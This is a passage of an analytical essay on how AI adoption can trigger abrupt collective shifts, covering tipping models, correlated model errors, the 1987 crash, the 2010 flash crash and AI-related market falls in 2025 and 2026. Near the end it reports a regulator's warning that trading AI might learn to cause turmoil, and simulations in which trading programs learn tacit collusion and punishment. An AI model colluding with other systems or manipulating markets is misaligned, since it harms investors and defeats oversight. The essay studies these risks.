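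A fold occurs only if feedback is strong enough that, over some range, each new participant brings in more than one other. In that case, withdrawing an AI system may not undo its effects. For example, companies might close their translation departments once enough competitors have done so, and universities might then stop training translators. If the AI system later proves unreliable, companies that want to return to human translators will find few to hire. This cannot happen in the stateless theory of performative prediction, where restoring the old model restores the old world.

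### Conditions that move too fast

In a fold, the resting state vanishes. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, describe a kind of tipping in which it survives but moves away too quickly. They call it rate-dependent tipping, though later researchers usually call it rate-induced tipping. Their simplest example is

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − 1, with λ = rt

Here x is the state of the system, λ is an outside condition, and r is the speed at which that condition changes. If λ stays fixed at any value, the system has a stable state at x = −λ − 1 and a threshold at x = −λ + 1, beyond which x grows without limit. The threshold is always 2 above the stable state, so no value of λ is dangerous in itself.

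Now let λ increase steadily, and write y = x + λ for the system's position relative to its surroundings. The stable state is then always at y = −1 and the threshold at y = 1, and the equation becomes

dy/dt = y² − 1 + r

The system keeps pace if y can stay constant, which requires y² = 1 − r. This equation has a real solution only if r is at most 1. The table shows a system that starts in its stable state.

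| Speed r | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | It follows, 0.29 behind the stable state |
| 0.9 | It follows, 0.68 behind |
| 0.99 | It follows, 0.90 behind |
| 1.01 | It crosses the threshold after 29 units of time |
| 1.1 | It crosses after 8 units |
| 2 | It crosses after 1.6 units |

λ is Lipschitz in every row, so its rate of change is bounded. Such a bound therefore rules out a sudden response only if it is below the system's critical speed, which depends on how strongly the system recovers from a push. The critical speed is also lower for a system that starts closer to its threshold. If the system starts at y = 0.5, for example, the critical speed is 0.75.

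But a short burst of fast change may be harmless. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2015) uses the same equation but lets λ rise by 3 in total, speeding up and then slowing down. Without random disturbances, the system escapes only if λ's top speed exceeds 3, three times the limit for steady change.

The published examples come mostly from climate science and ecology. In one model of peat soil, the soil has a stable state at every fixed temperature, but fast enough warming triggers a burst of carbon release. Applying the idea to institutions is an analogy, though a reasonable one where falling behind makes it harder to catch up. For example, an inspectorate that can't keep up with new AI products may need so many staff to handle complaints about old ones that it has fewer people to examine the next. With ten years to hire and train staff, it might handle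 the same products comfortably. Nobody can calculate a threshold like r = 1 for an inspectorate, and the model is not evidence that real institutions are near such a limit.

### Many decisions from one source

People can also act in unison without watching one another, because they rely on the same model or information. Researchers call widespread reliance on one algorithm "monoculture," by analogy with a crop that a single disease can destroy.

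Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for the effect. Suppose N actors each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two actors' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of actors grows, but the second stays the same. If 10,000 buyers each misjudge a price with a standard deviation of £10, independent errors almost cancel, leaving the average off by about 10p. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by about £7, and adding another million buyers would make almost no difference.

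Correlation stops separate changes from cancelling out or spreading over time, even though it doesn't make any individual decision more abrupt. If a thousand lenders each revise their own credit rules every few years, total lending hardly changes in any one week. But if they all rent the same model, a single update changes the rules for every borrower on the same day.

Monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, consider two firms that each hire one person, in random order, from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the second firm relies on the same ranking, with the same mistakes, whereas its own evaluator would have judged the candidates independently. They prove that, under fairly general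 conditions, some algorithms are accurate enough that each firm prefers them whatever the other does, yet the two firms together would hire better people if both used humans. The theorem is about the quality of decisions, not how suddenly they change. The loss may also be modest, since *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on it in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk there doesn't seem grave.

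Using different companies' models may provide less variety than it seems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

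Kim and colleagues then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been weak, so the gap isn't purely a measure of error.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of this agreement is excessive. Models may fail together because some questions are hard for everyone. When they allowed for each question's difficulty, the excess correlation shrank greatly, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, the models looked unrelated, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. Adding more varied models made the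 correlation reappear. They conclude that it isn't yet possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

The objection matters most for remedies. If models make the same mistakes because the questions are hard, switching to another model won't make the mistakes less alike, and human experts may fail on the same questions. For a bank or regulator facing a thousand identical mistakes in one day, the damage is much the same whatever the cause. But the objection weakens the claim that replacing people with AI systems makes mistakes more alike.

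### Why the total is often smooth

Each person's response to a cutoff is abrupt. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children partly on how many books their parents own, because the number predicts success. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books. In the paper's model, people change their features only if doing so gets them accepted and acceptance is worth more to them than what they give up. They therefore either move exactly to the cutoff or don't change at all.

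*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) shows that if everyone is perfectly informed, their combined response is abrupt too. Suppose a bank lends to people with a credit score of at least 620, there are ten applicants at every score, and each applicant is willing to raise their score by up to 30 points to get a loan. Everyone between 590 and 619 moves to 620, so 310 people now have that score. If the bank then raises the cutoff to 621 before anyone can react, the change excludes all 310 of them, instead of the ten it would have excluded if nobody had moved.

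Real data often look different. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that American credit scores from 2003 had no visible jump at 620, a cutoff many lenders used at the time. Restaurant ratings on the review site Yelp had no significant jump where the site rounds up to the next half star, although a higher rating brings in customers and restaurants could post fake reviews. In an experiment in Kenya, an app paid participants if it classified them as high earners. Even participants who could see its formula responded very differently from one another, and many who couldn't see it changed their behaviour in the wrong direction.

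New York's school-leaving exams are an exception, as their scores did jump at the pass mark. Teachers who graded the papers knew exactly where the mark was and could add the missing points. After reforms in 2012 largely took away that power, the jump disappeared, although students had as much reason as before to reach the mark. So a smooth total seems to depend on people's imperfect knowledge of the rule or imperfect control over their results. The credit scores are weaker evidence, since lenders used various cutoffs and also considered other information.

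Differences in cost aren't enough to smooth the total in this model. Someone with higher costs may stay put, but nobody has a reason to stop just short of the cutoff. Independent errors do smooth it. If people misjudge the cutoff by random amounts with standard deviation σ, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the distribution of scores changes by at most

(change in the cutoff) / 2σ

measured by total variation, the same distance that appeared in the conformal guarantees. If people misjudge the cutoff by 20 points and the bank moves it by four, at most 10 per cent of the distribution changes. If they misjudge it by only two points, the bound is 100 per cent and guarantees nothing.

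Independent errors in applicants' responses also ensure that there is always a cutoff that is at least locally stable. If applicants are instead perfectly informed and even a few randomly chosen people never adapt, no stable cutoff exists, and retraining moves the cutoff back and forth between two values.

In cascades, differences between people can do more to prevent sudden jumps. In the bell-curve version of Granovetter's model, no fold can occur as the mean changes if the spread of thresholds is above about 40 points. Each joiner then directly brings in fewer than one other person on average, so the chain dies out. This is the same kind of condition as ρ < 1 in repeated retraining. At a spread of 50, lowering the mean threshold by one point adds at most about four participants per hundred people. A moderate spread still allows sudden jumps, and in Granovetter's example, increasing the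 spread from just below 12.2 to just above it set off the riot.

Delays and the costs of changing course spread a response over time if they vary across the people or firms responding. Suppose every firm in an industry decides on the same day to replace its software supplier but must wait for its contract to end. If the contracts end evenly throughout the year, about a twelfth of the firms switch each month. If they all end on 31 December, the delay only postpones the jump. Fixed costs can make the jump larger, because people ignore many small changes and then respond to all of them at once.

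### How AI use changes these conditions

The smoothing effect of errors depends on their independence. Suppose applicants still misjudge the cutoff by 20 points, but most of them ask similar AI models where it is, so their errors have a correlation of 0.75. The shared part of the errors moves everyone in the same direction, so only the independent part smooths the response. That part has a standard deviation of only 10, and the limit on how much the distribution can change doubles to 20 per cent.

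Some forecasting results suggest that correlations this high are possible. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The models are now old, and some may have seen the answers in training. For copies of one model, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the same formula, a million copies would be worth less than 1.5.

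AI may also reduce delay. Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025) reports that Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that AI's speed and automatic operation could create new, widespread problems. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders in a simulated market acted on their expectations with almost no friction. Human investors often hesitate or fail to act, which slows the total response. An AI assistant that finds the cutoff and fills in the forms would bring applicants closer to the perfectly informed people in the theory, though this has not yet been observed.

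The evidence suggests that AI models imitate others less than people do. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated a classic herding experiment with language models in place of financial professionals. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the models followed their private information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for people. Cascades appeared in at most 9 per cent of the models' decisions and about 20 per cent of the people's. Replacing people with models could therefore make Granovetter's kind of cascade rarer, though it could also make shared errors more common. But Hansen and Lee could also induce the models to herd, and no experiment has yet tested whether models herd more under stress.

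Results about imitation may not carry over from one model to another. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) simulated groups of language models agreeing on a name for something, and measured what share of agents must insist on a different name before the rest switch. The share ranged from 2 per cent with one model to 67 per cent with another. Upgrading the model could therefore change how easily a population switches, even if the new model scores no worse on any test of individual performance.

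Correlation is also useful when the shared judgement is right. Ross and colleagues put language models into a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random. The more models took part, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value. But when every model received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, adding models moved the price further from the true value. With only models trading, the average error was five to seven times the baseline. Each run used copies of a single model, the most extreme form of monoculture.

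In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar errors. The finding rests on 21 pairs of models, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent comparisons would give.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have numerous equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so variety is still available. The obstacle, which Kleinberg and Raghavan identified, is that each firm may do best by choosing the most accurate model even if all firms would gain from variety. Independent errors and delays that spread responses out are among the main reasons to expect a smooth total response, and on present evidence they are the ones AI use most clearly weakens.

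### Early-warning signals

A system approaching a fold may show signs in advance. It can behave like a ball in a bowl that is slowly becoming shallower. After each nudge, the ball takes longer to return to the bottom and wanders further from it. Ecologists and climate scientists call this slower recovery critical slowing down. They look for it in the variance of the system's record and in its autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before.

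Suppose a few extra people join in briefly in the crowd with a spread of 12.2. With a mean threshold of 40, only 2 per cent of the disturbance is left after one round. The figure rises to 19 per cent at a mean of 30, 55 per cent at 26, and 91 per cent at 25, just before the jump. Most of the warning therefore comes in the last few points of a long decline in the mean. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) likewise finds that in some systems the usual signs may appear only very close to the fold.

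The warning signals have worked in a real ecosystem. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers added top predators to a lake over three years while monitoring a neighbouring lake for comparison. The signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. But *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) reports that in a model of cloud cover, autocorrelation never rose before the tipping point and variance rose for only one of the five variables.

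In rate-induced tipping, the bowl slides sideways but keeps its shape, so there is less reason to expect a warning. Ritchie and Sieber added random disturbances to the equation above and set the speed of change slightly too low to cause tipping on its own. Autocorrelation had only just begun to rise when the change was fastest, and variance rose noticeably only after that. But most escapes came later still, so the signals gave some warning. *Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models* (2022) also found that both signals rose before rate-induced tipping in a simple model of Atlantic Ocean circulation.

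An operator gets more warning when the speed rises gradually than when it jumps. In the steady-drift equation, the system recovers from small disturbances at a rate of 2√(1 − r). If r rises gradually from 0 to 0.99, that rate falls from 2 to 0.2, which careful measurement could detect. If r jumps from 0.1 to 1.1, there is no period of slow recovery to measure before the system starts to escape.

Transitions that happen by chance are even harder to predict, because the stable state neither weakens nor shifts beforehand. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) describes a debate over whether warning signals help predict them, and cites simulations in which the signals gave more false alarms.

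The method cannot distinguish Granovetter's two crowds. Before the window breaks, both consist of 100 people standing still, so any statistic calculated from their behaviour would be the same for both. An observer would have to measure people's thresholds instead. This may sometimes be feasible, since *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites controlled experiments with people in which measurable features of the group predicted where the tipping point would be. For an AI release, that would mean asking banks, schools or ministries how many others would have to act before they did, though such a survey may miss the one institution whose threshold decides the outcome.

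## Financial markets' reactions to AI

Investors can react to an AI release within minutes, and exchanges record every trade, so share prices are the most detailed record of abrupt responses to AI. But they are hard to interpret, because a sudden fall may mean that investors have learned something about the future, or only that they are selling because others are.

### Risk from inside the market

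The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin distinguish endogenous risk, from shocks that the financial system itself generates and amplifies, from exogenous risk, from shocks that arrive from outside. Danielsson (2024), in the lecture slides *Endogenous Risk*, compares them to poker and roulette. A roulette player's bet has no effect on the wheel, but a poker player's bet changes what the other players do. ("Outside" here means outside the financial system, so a new AI model is an exogenous shock to the stock market.)

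The standard illustration of how people's reactions can reinforce each other is London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that closed two days after it opened in June 2000 because it swayed. Its designers had expected the sideways push of people's steps mostly to cancel out. But when the deck moved a little, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which brought them into time with the sway and pushed the deck further. The Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics uses the bridge to explain financial crises. Investors' reactions usually cancel out too, because the same news leads some to buy and others to sell, but a crisis can begin when they all react alike.

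A risk model can turn investors into such a crowd:

1. A fund estimates its risk from recent price movements and sets a limit on it.
2. Prices fall for some outside reason, and the estimate rises above the limit.
3. The fund sells shares to get back under the limit.
4. If the fund is small and alone, its sale hardly affects the price, and the model has done its job. If many funds use similar models, their sales push the price down further.
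5. The new fall raises every fund's estimate again, and they return to step 3.

Let m be the further fall that this selling causes for each 1 per cent by which prices have already dropped. An outside shock of s per cent then grows to a total fall of

s / (1 − m)

Suppose each fund adds 0.001 to m. With 100 funds, a shock of 2 per cent becomes a fall of 2.2 per cent. With 900 funds the fall is 20 per cent, and with 950 it is 40 per cent. At 1,000 funds the formula sets no limit on the fall, which ends only when other buyers step in. A forecast fitted to the years with 100 funds would badly underestimate the danger at 900, even though the model the funds use and the outside shocks were the same.

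*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) describes the equilibrium level of risk as a fixed point, meaning that when investors perceive that level and act on it, it turns out to be the actual level. Similarly, a performatively stable model is right about the data it helps to produce. Being right doesn't make the outcome good in either case.

### October 1987 and May 2010

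Portfolio insurance was a trading rule meant to keep an investor's losses below a set amount. In a simple version, a fund with $100 million and a floor of $80 million holds shares worth three times the $20 million difference, or $60 million, and keeps the rest in cash. If shares fall by 10 per cent, the fund is worth $94 million. It should now hold 3 × $14 million = $42 million in shares, so it sells $12 million of its remaining $54 million. By selling as prices fall, the fund should never reach the floor.

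This guarantee depends on share prices changing smoothly. If shares fall by more than a third before the fund can trade, its value will drop below the guaranteed floor. With a multiple of five, a fall of more than a fifth is enough. A single fund could reasonably ignore that possibility, but widespread use of the rule made such a fall more likely.

The presidential task force on the crash, chaired by Nicholas Brady, estimated in 1988 that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. Prices fell by about 10 per cent in the three days to Friday 16 October 1987, which the task force estimated should have led portfolio insurers to sell at least $12 billion. They had sold less than $4 billion by the weekend, and other traders, who could guess that the rest was coming, had a reason to sell first. On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies,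 fell 508 points, or 22.6 per cent. Portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of share-index futures that day, more than 40 per cent of the volume excluding market makers on the floor.

Portfolio insurance can't fully explain the 1987 crash. The economist Richard Roll pointed out that markets also crashed in countries where hardly anyone used it. The crash did little visible harm to production, since the American economy kept growing through 1988.

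The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was far quicker. According to a joint report by staff at the two American market regulators, a large fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers were holding on to the contracts. The futures fell by more than 5 per cent in the four and a half minutes to 2:45:28. The exchange's computer then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

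By about three o'clock most shares were back near their earlier prices, but investors had already made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of moments before. The exchanges cancelled these trades afterwards. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the fall by placing orders he meant to cancel. The sell program was simple and followed its users' instructions. It failed because it treated high volume as a sign of many buyers, and its own selling helped make that sign misleading.

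### What a jump in prices shows

A jump in prices is not by itself a sign of instability. A share's price depends on profits many years ahead, so it should change at once when investors learn something about those years. In the simplest formula, a share that pays a dividend D, expected to grow at a rate g for ever, is worth

D / (r − g)

where r is the return investors require. With a dividend of $1, r at 8 per cent and g at 6 per cent, the share is worth $50. If investors lower g to 5.5 per cent, it is worth $40. The price has dropped by a fifth in a moment, although next year's profits will be only about half a per cent lower than investors had expected, and the company may not have changed anything it does.

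Showing that a fall in share prices has become unstable requires evidence beyond the fall itself. One sign is forced selling, when investors sell because of a rule, a loan or a risk limit rather than because they have changed their minds about a company. Another is tighter credit. If lower share prices stop firms from borrowing, and they cancel projects or lay people off, the fall has affected the real economy. A third sign is a quick rebound without new information, which suggests that sellers had pushed the price too low.

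### DeepSeek, January 2025

On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost about 17 per cent of its value, or nearly $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any American company. The Chinese firm DeepSeek had released a reasoning model, R1, that rivalled leading American ones and that anyone could download. Investors feared that if good models needed less computing power, AI companies would buy fewer chips.

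President Trump had threatened Colombia with tariffs that Sunday but dropped the threat the same night. On Monday the Dow rose while chipmakers and power companies fell, as one would expect from news about AI but not from a general fear of tariffs.

The timing is odd if markets respond immediately to news. DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, and had published the low training cost of a previous model in December. The main change over the weekend was that DeepSeek drew more attention, as its app climbed to the top of Apple's American download chart. The prices are consistent with investors needing a week to judge a technical claim, or with each investor selling on realising that the others had noticed.

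Nvidia rose about 9 per cent the next day, and by 20 February it was within about 2 per cent of its level before the fall. It fell again in the spring, when tariffs were the main news. By early October 2026 it had reached a record value of about $5.7 trillion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Cheaper models had not reduced the demand for chips. The episode is good evidence that releasing a model can set off an abrupt response, though the response was a change in investors' forecasts, and the new forecasts were largely wrong.

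### A declared fiction, February 2026

Software investors had a different fear in early 2026, that AI agents would do the work customers paid software firms for. In early February, after Anthropic released plug-ins for legal and other office tasks, shares in the information company Thomson Reuters fell about 16 per cent in a day. On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and the investor Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written as a memo from June 2028.

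In the essay, companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. Unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent. Well-paid people can no longer repay their mortgages, software companies default on their debts, and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, falls by 38 per cent. The essay was presented as "a scenario, not a prediction", as Kawa notes in *Software stocks crater as independent research piece details potential AI dystopian scenario*. By eleven on Monday morning, the post announcing it had 4.5 million views.

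The Dow fell more than 800 points that day, or 1.66 per cent, with software shares hit especially hard, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The week the AI scare turned real*. Tariffs were also in the news, because the Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's import duties on the Friday and he had announced replacements. But the pattern of losses suggests that the essay mattered too. Kawa's list of heavy losers includes Visa, Mastercard and American Express, which the essay had named as firms that agents might bypass to avoid fees. No one has measured how much of the Dow's fall was due to the essay, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says only that the dip may have been "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

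An essay without new facts should not move an efficient market much, unless it draws investors' attention to something they had overlooked. Claudio Irigoyen of Bank of America, quoted by Lichtenberg, offered another explanation: crowded positions and multiple equilibria, "similar to a bank run triggered by unfounded rumors of insolvency". In a bank run, each depositor does best by doing what the others do, whether that is staying or withdrawing. A story that everyone knows everyone has read can then move the crowd from one equilibrium to the other even if nobody believes it, as in a threshold cascade.

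Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, sets out its case:

- Job advertisements for software engineers were up 11 per cent on the year, and surveys showed daily use of generative AI at work holding steady.
- AI may improve itself quickly, but that doesn't make firms adopt it equally quickly. New technologies usually follow an S-curve, with slow early adoption, then a rapid rise, then saturation.
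- Replacing office workers on the scale of the essay would take far more computing power. Demand would drive up its price until people were cheaper for some tasks.
- Higher productivity lowers prices and raises real incomes. For total demand to collapse, wages would have to collapse too, and the owners of AI would have to spend none of their profits.

The last point is the strongest, because it identifies what the essay has to assume. A milder scenario is still possible, in which output grows while wages stagnate for decades, as they did in early industrial Britain. The points about adoption are weaker, since they extrapolate from how firms have adopted technology so far. An S-curve is smooth, but its middle can be steep, and we can't tell from steady use in early 2026 when the steep part will begin. Goldman Sachs still thought gradual adoption was most likely but acknowledged that the effects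 might come sooner than the ten-year cycle in its forecasts.

So far the labour market has been closer to Citadel Securities' view. US unemployment was 4 per cent in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), though partly because people had left the workforce.

The Dow was above 53,000 by 4 November, well over its level before the essay. Few of the software companies are in the index, so its recovery is little evidence of how their shares did. A more troubling event came three days after the fall, when the payments company Block announced that it would cut its staff by 40 per cent and credited AI. Its shares rose nearly 14 per cent the next day. If investors reward layoffs they attribute to AI, other managers have a reason to announce some, whether or not AI can do the work. Expectations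 about AI could then lead to real job losses, but one company is thin evidence that this has happened at many firms.

### The fall of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, the S&P 500 fell 4.4 per cent, its largest one-day drop since the tariff announcement of April 2025. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia lost 9.3 per cent and AMD 17.3 per cent. Two days earlier, American voters had approved most of 41 local measures to slow data-centre construction and given the Democrats control of Congress. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) linked the fall to fears that data-centre construction would slow.

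*Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) describes a market that had a full day to react before it fell. The S&P 500 rose 1.6 per cent on the Wednesday, and investors were already distinguishing between companies. Vistra, which generates electricity, lost 14 per cent and Vertiv, which makes data-centre equipment, lost 13 per cent, while some of the technology giants that pay for data centres rose. That looks like an orderly response to specific news. Then Asian markets fell overnight, Qualcomm and Arm dropped by 11 per cent after weak results, oil prices rebounded, and the selling spread to almost everything connected with AI.

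The fall did not spread to every sector. Four of the index's eleven were up during Thursday's trading, and the day's economic data were fairly good. So the fall was mainly about AI, but the votes were only one of several reasons to worry about AI. Associated Press' *AI stocks halt their brutal, worldwide sell-off* (2026) mentions two older ones: the rising cost of borrowing to build data centres and the suspicion that AI shares were a bubble.

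The table follows the S&P 500 over the next month.

| Closing date, 2026 | S&P 500 | Change since 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November | 7,688.62 | |
| 5 November | 7,353.73 | −4.4% |
| 6 November | 7,376.86 | −4.1% |
| 11 November | 7,619.38 | −0.9% |
| 20 November | 6,910.39 | −10.1% |
| 27 November | 7,298.34 | −5.1% |
| 4 December | 7,297.07 | −5.1% |

The index recovered about four-fifths of Thursday's loss in four trading days. Investors may have oversold on Thursday, but good news also helps explain the rebound. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported a smaller loss than analysts had expected and raised its revenue forecast, and its shares rose 24.7 per cent in a day (Associated Press, *AI stocks rebound, and Wall Street nearly returns to where it was*, 2026).

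The second fall was deeper and has less to do with how people respond to AI systems. On 20 November the S&P 500 lost 3.7 per cent and Nvidia nearly 14 per cent. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, points to declining confidence in AI spending and tighter credit, but also to a scandal over which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lost his job, and a reported investigation of the company's accounts. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 was heading for its worst November since 2008 even after a rebound. By 4 December, after reports that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, the index was slightly below its close on the day of the first fall.

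#### Forced selling

Unlike the episodes of 2025 and February 2026, the November falls come with figures for forced selling. 金融界's *大摩复盘美股暴跌* (2026), a Chinese summary of a note by Morgan Stanley's derivatives team, reports that leveraged exchange-traded funds had to sell $57 billion of American shares on 5 November, the most since records began in 2007. Such a fund promises a multiple n of an index's return each day. If it starts the day with assets A and the index changes by r, it must then trade

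A × n × (n − 1) × r

A fund with $100 million in assets that targets double the index's return holds $200 million of exposure. If the index falls 10 per cent, the exposure drops to $180 million and the fund's assets to $80 million. To keep its exposure at twice its assets, the fund can hold only $160 million, so it sells $20 million, matching the formula. A fund of the same size that targets triple the return sells $60 million. Even a fund that targets the opposite of the index's return has to sell $20 million, since n × (n − 1) is 2 when n = −1. All of these funds buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, which makes m larger.

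Hedge funds also cut their borrowing relative to their assets that day by the fifth-largest amount since 2010. But they had been reducing their positions since June, so part of the retreat was gradual. Goldman Sachs estimated that rule-based trend-following funds sold another $57 billion of shares over the month to late November, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff*. These funds could start buying if prices recovered.

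These figures show that feedback occurred, but not how much of the fall it caused. American shares lost roughly $3 trillion on 5 November, more than fifty times the $57 billion that the leveraged funds had to sell. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a few trades at a lower price also reduce the value of shares that nobody sold. To separate the effects of news and feedback, one would need to know how far sales of $57 billion move prices on a day when most other investors are also selling.

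#### Credit, jobs and construction

The evidence of harm to the real economy is weaker. Credit had tightened, but mostly before the crash and for other reasons. The yield on ten-year government bonds had risen above 5.3 per cent in October because of worries about inflation and public debt, and it fell on the day of the crash. Expensive credit was therefore at least as much a cause of the crash as a result of it. Nvidia reported that its revenue had doubled in a year, and it raised its forecast for 2027. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, add that consumer confidence rose sharply in November.

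Employers did cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 85,000. But an economist quoted by Xinhua named construction as one of the few bright spots, and a halt to building data centres would probably show up there early. One month is also too short a time to judge, because a decision in November to cancel a data centre planned for 2028 would hardly affect the figures yet.

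### Bond yields around model releases

Single episodes can't show whether markets usually react to AI releases, because journalists may remember only the dramatic days. Event studies address this by measuring prices before and after every release on a list. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi did this for American bonds in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), using major releases from 2023 and 2024. They found that yields on long-term government, inflation-linked and corporate bonds typically fell around a release and stayed lower for weeks, and they describe these movements as economically large.

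The direction is surprising. In the standard theory,

real interest rate = impatience + a × expected growth

where a measures how much less people value extra income when they are richer. People who expect to be rich soon see little point in saving, so lenders have to offer them more. If investors took each release as a sign of an AI boom, yields should have risen. They should also have risen if investors came to fear a catastrophe, since there is no point in saving for a future one won't see. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors either lowered their expectations of growth or thought both extremes, a world of plenty and human extinction, less likely than before.

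*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extends the method to open models, which anyone can download. Long-term yields fell after releases of closed models and rose after releases of open ones. The study checks this difference with permutation tests, which compare the changes around real releases with those around placebo dates. If randomly relabelled dates often produce gaps as large as the real ones, the difference could easily be due to chance.

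Even with such tests, the evidence is fragile. Bond yields respond to inflation figures and central bank meetings, which fall within weeks of almost any model release. Developers now release models so often that the period after one release overlaps with the period before the next. It is also unclear when the news reaches investors, who may learn about a model from leaks or, as with DeepSeek, a week late.

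If the effect is real, it is abrupt only in a weak sense. A fall of a tenth of a percentage point in a 30-year bond's yield, for example, would raise its price by about 1.5 per cent. That matters to a government borrowing trillions, but movements of that size are routine in financial markets. An average taken over weeks also doesn't distinguish a sudden change in yields from a gradual one.

### AI systems as traders

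Investors in all these episodes were reacting to AI, but they could also let AI trade for them, which would change how the market reacts to everything. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also said a trading system could learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. The committee did not report a case of either.

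Experiments support some of the concern. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), put several trading programs into a simulated market. Each program learned by trial and error, had some information about an asset's true value, and could not communicate with the others. If all of them trade heavily on that information, the price soon reflects it and little profit is left. The programs learned to trade less heavily, and earned more than traders would if they competed.

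The trading programs held back from heavy trading in two ways. In some markets, they learned to punish rivals. When a price move suggested that one program was trading too heavily, the others traded heavily too, until cheating was no longer profitable. In other markets, they held back because they shared a flaw in how they learned. A program that traded heavily and lost money tended to abandon heavy trading for good, so it never got the further results that would have shown the loss was bad luck. Regulators could look for signs of punishment, but the shared flaw involves no agreement or threat for them to find.

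This sort of collusion makes prices slower to reflect information, which is harmful but falls short of a crash. The punishment strategy is more worrying for stability because it has a cutoff, so a slight extra price movement can switch every program from cautious to heavy trading at once. It is unknown whether this would happen outside a simulation, since real markets contain many other traders, and programs that learn by trial and error would lose a lot of money while learning.

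Language models behave differently from such programs. In Hansen and Lee's herding experiment, the models copied one another less than human professionals did, which would make m smaller. But in the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, models that all read the same misleading comments moved the price together. If AI agents managed a large share of investors' money, an essay like Citrini's would be a natural test of which effect is stronger.

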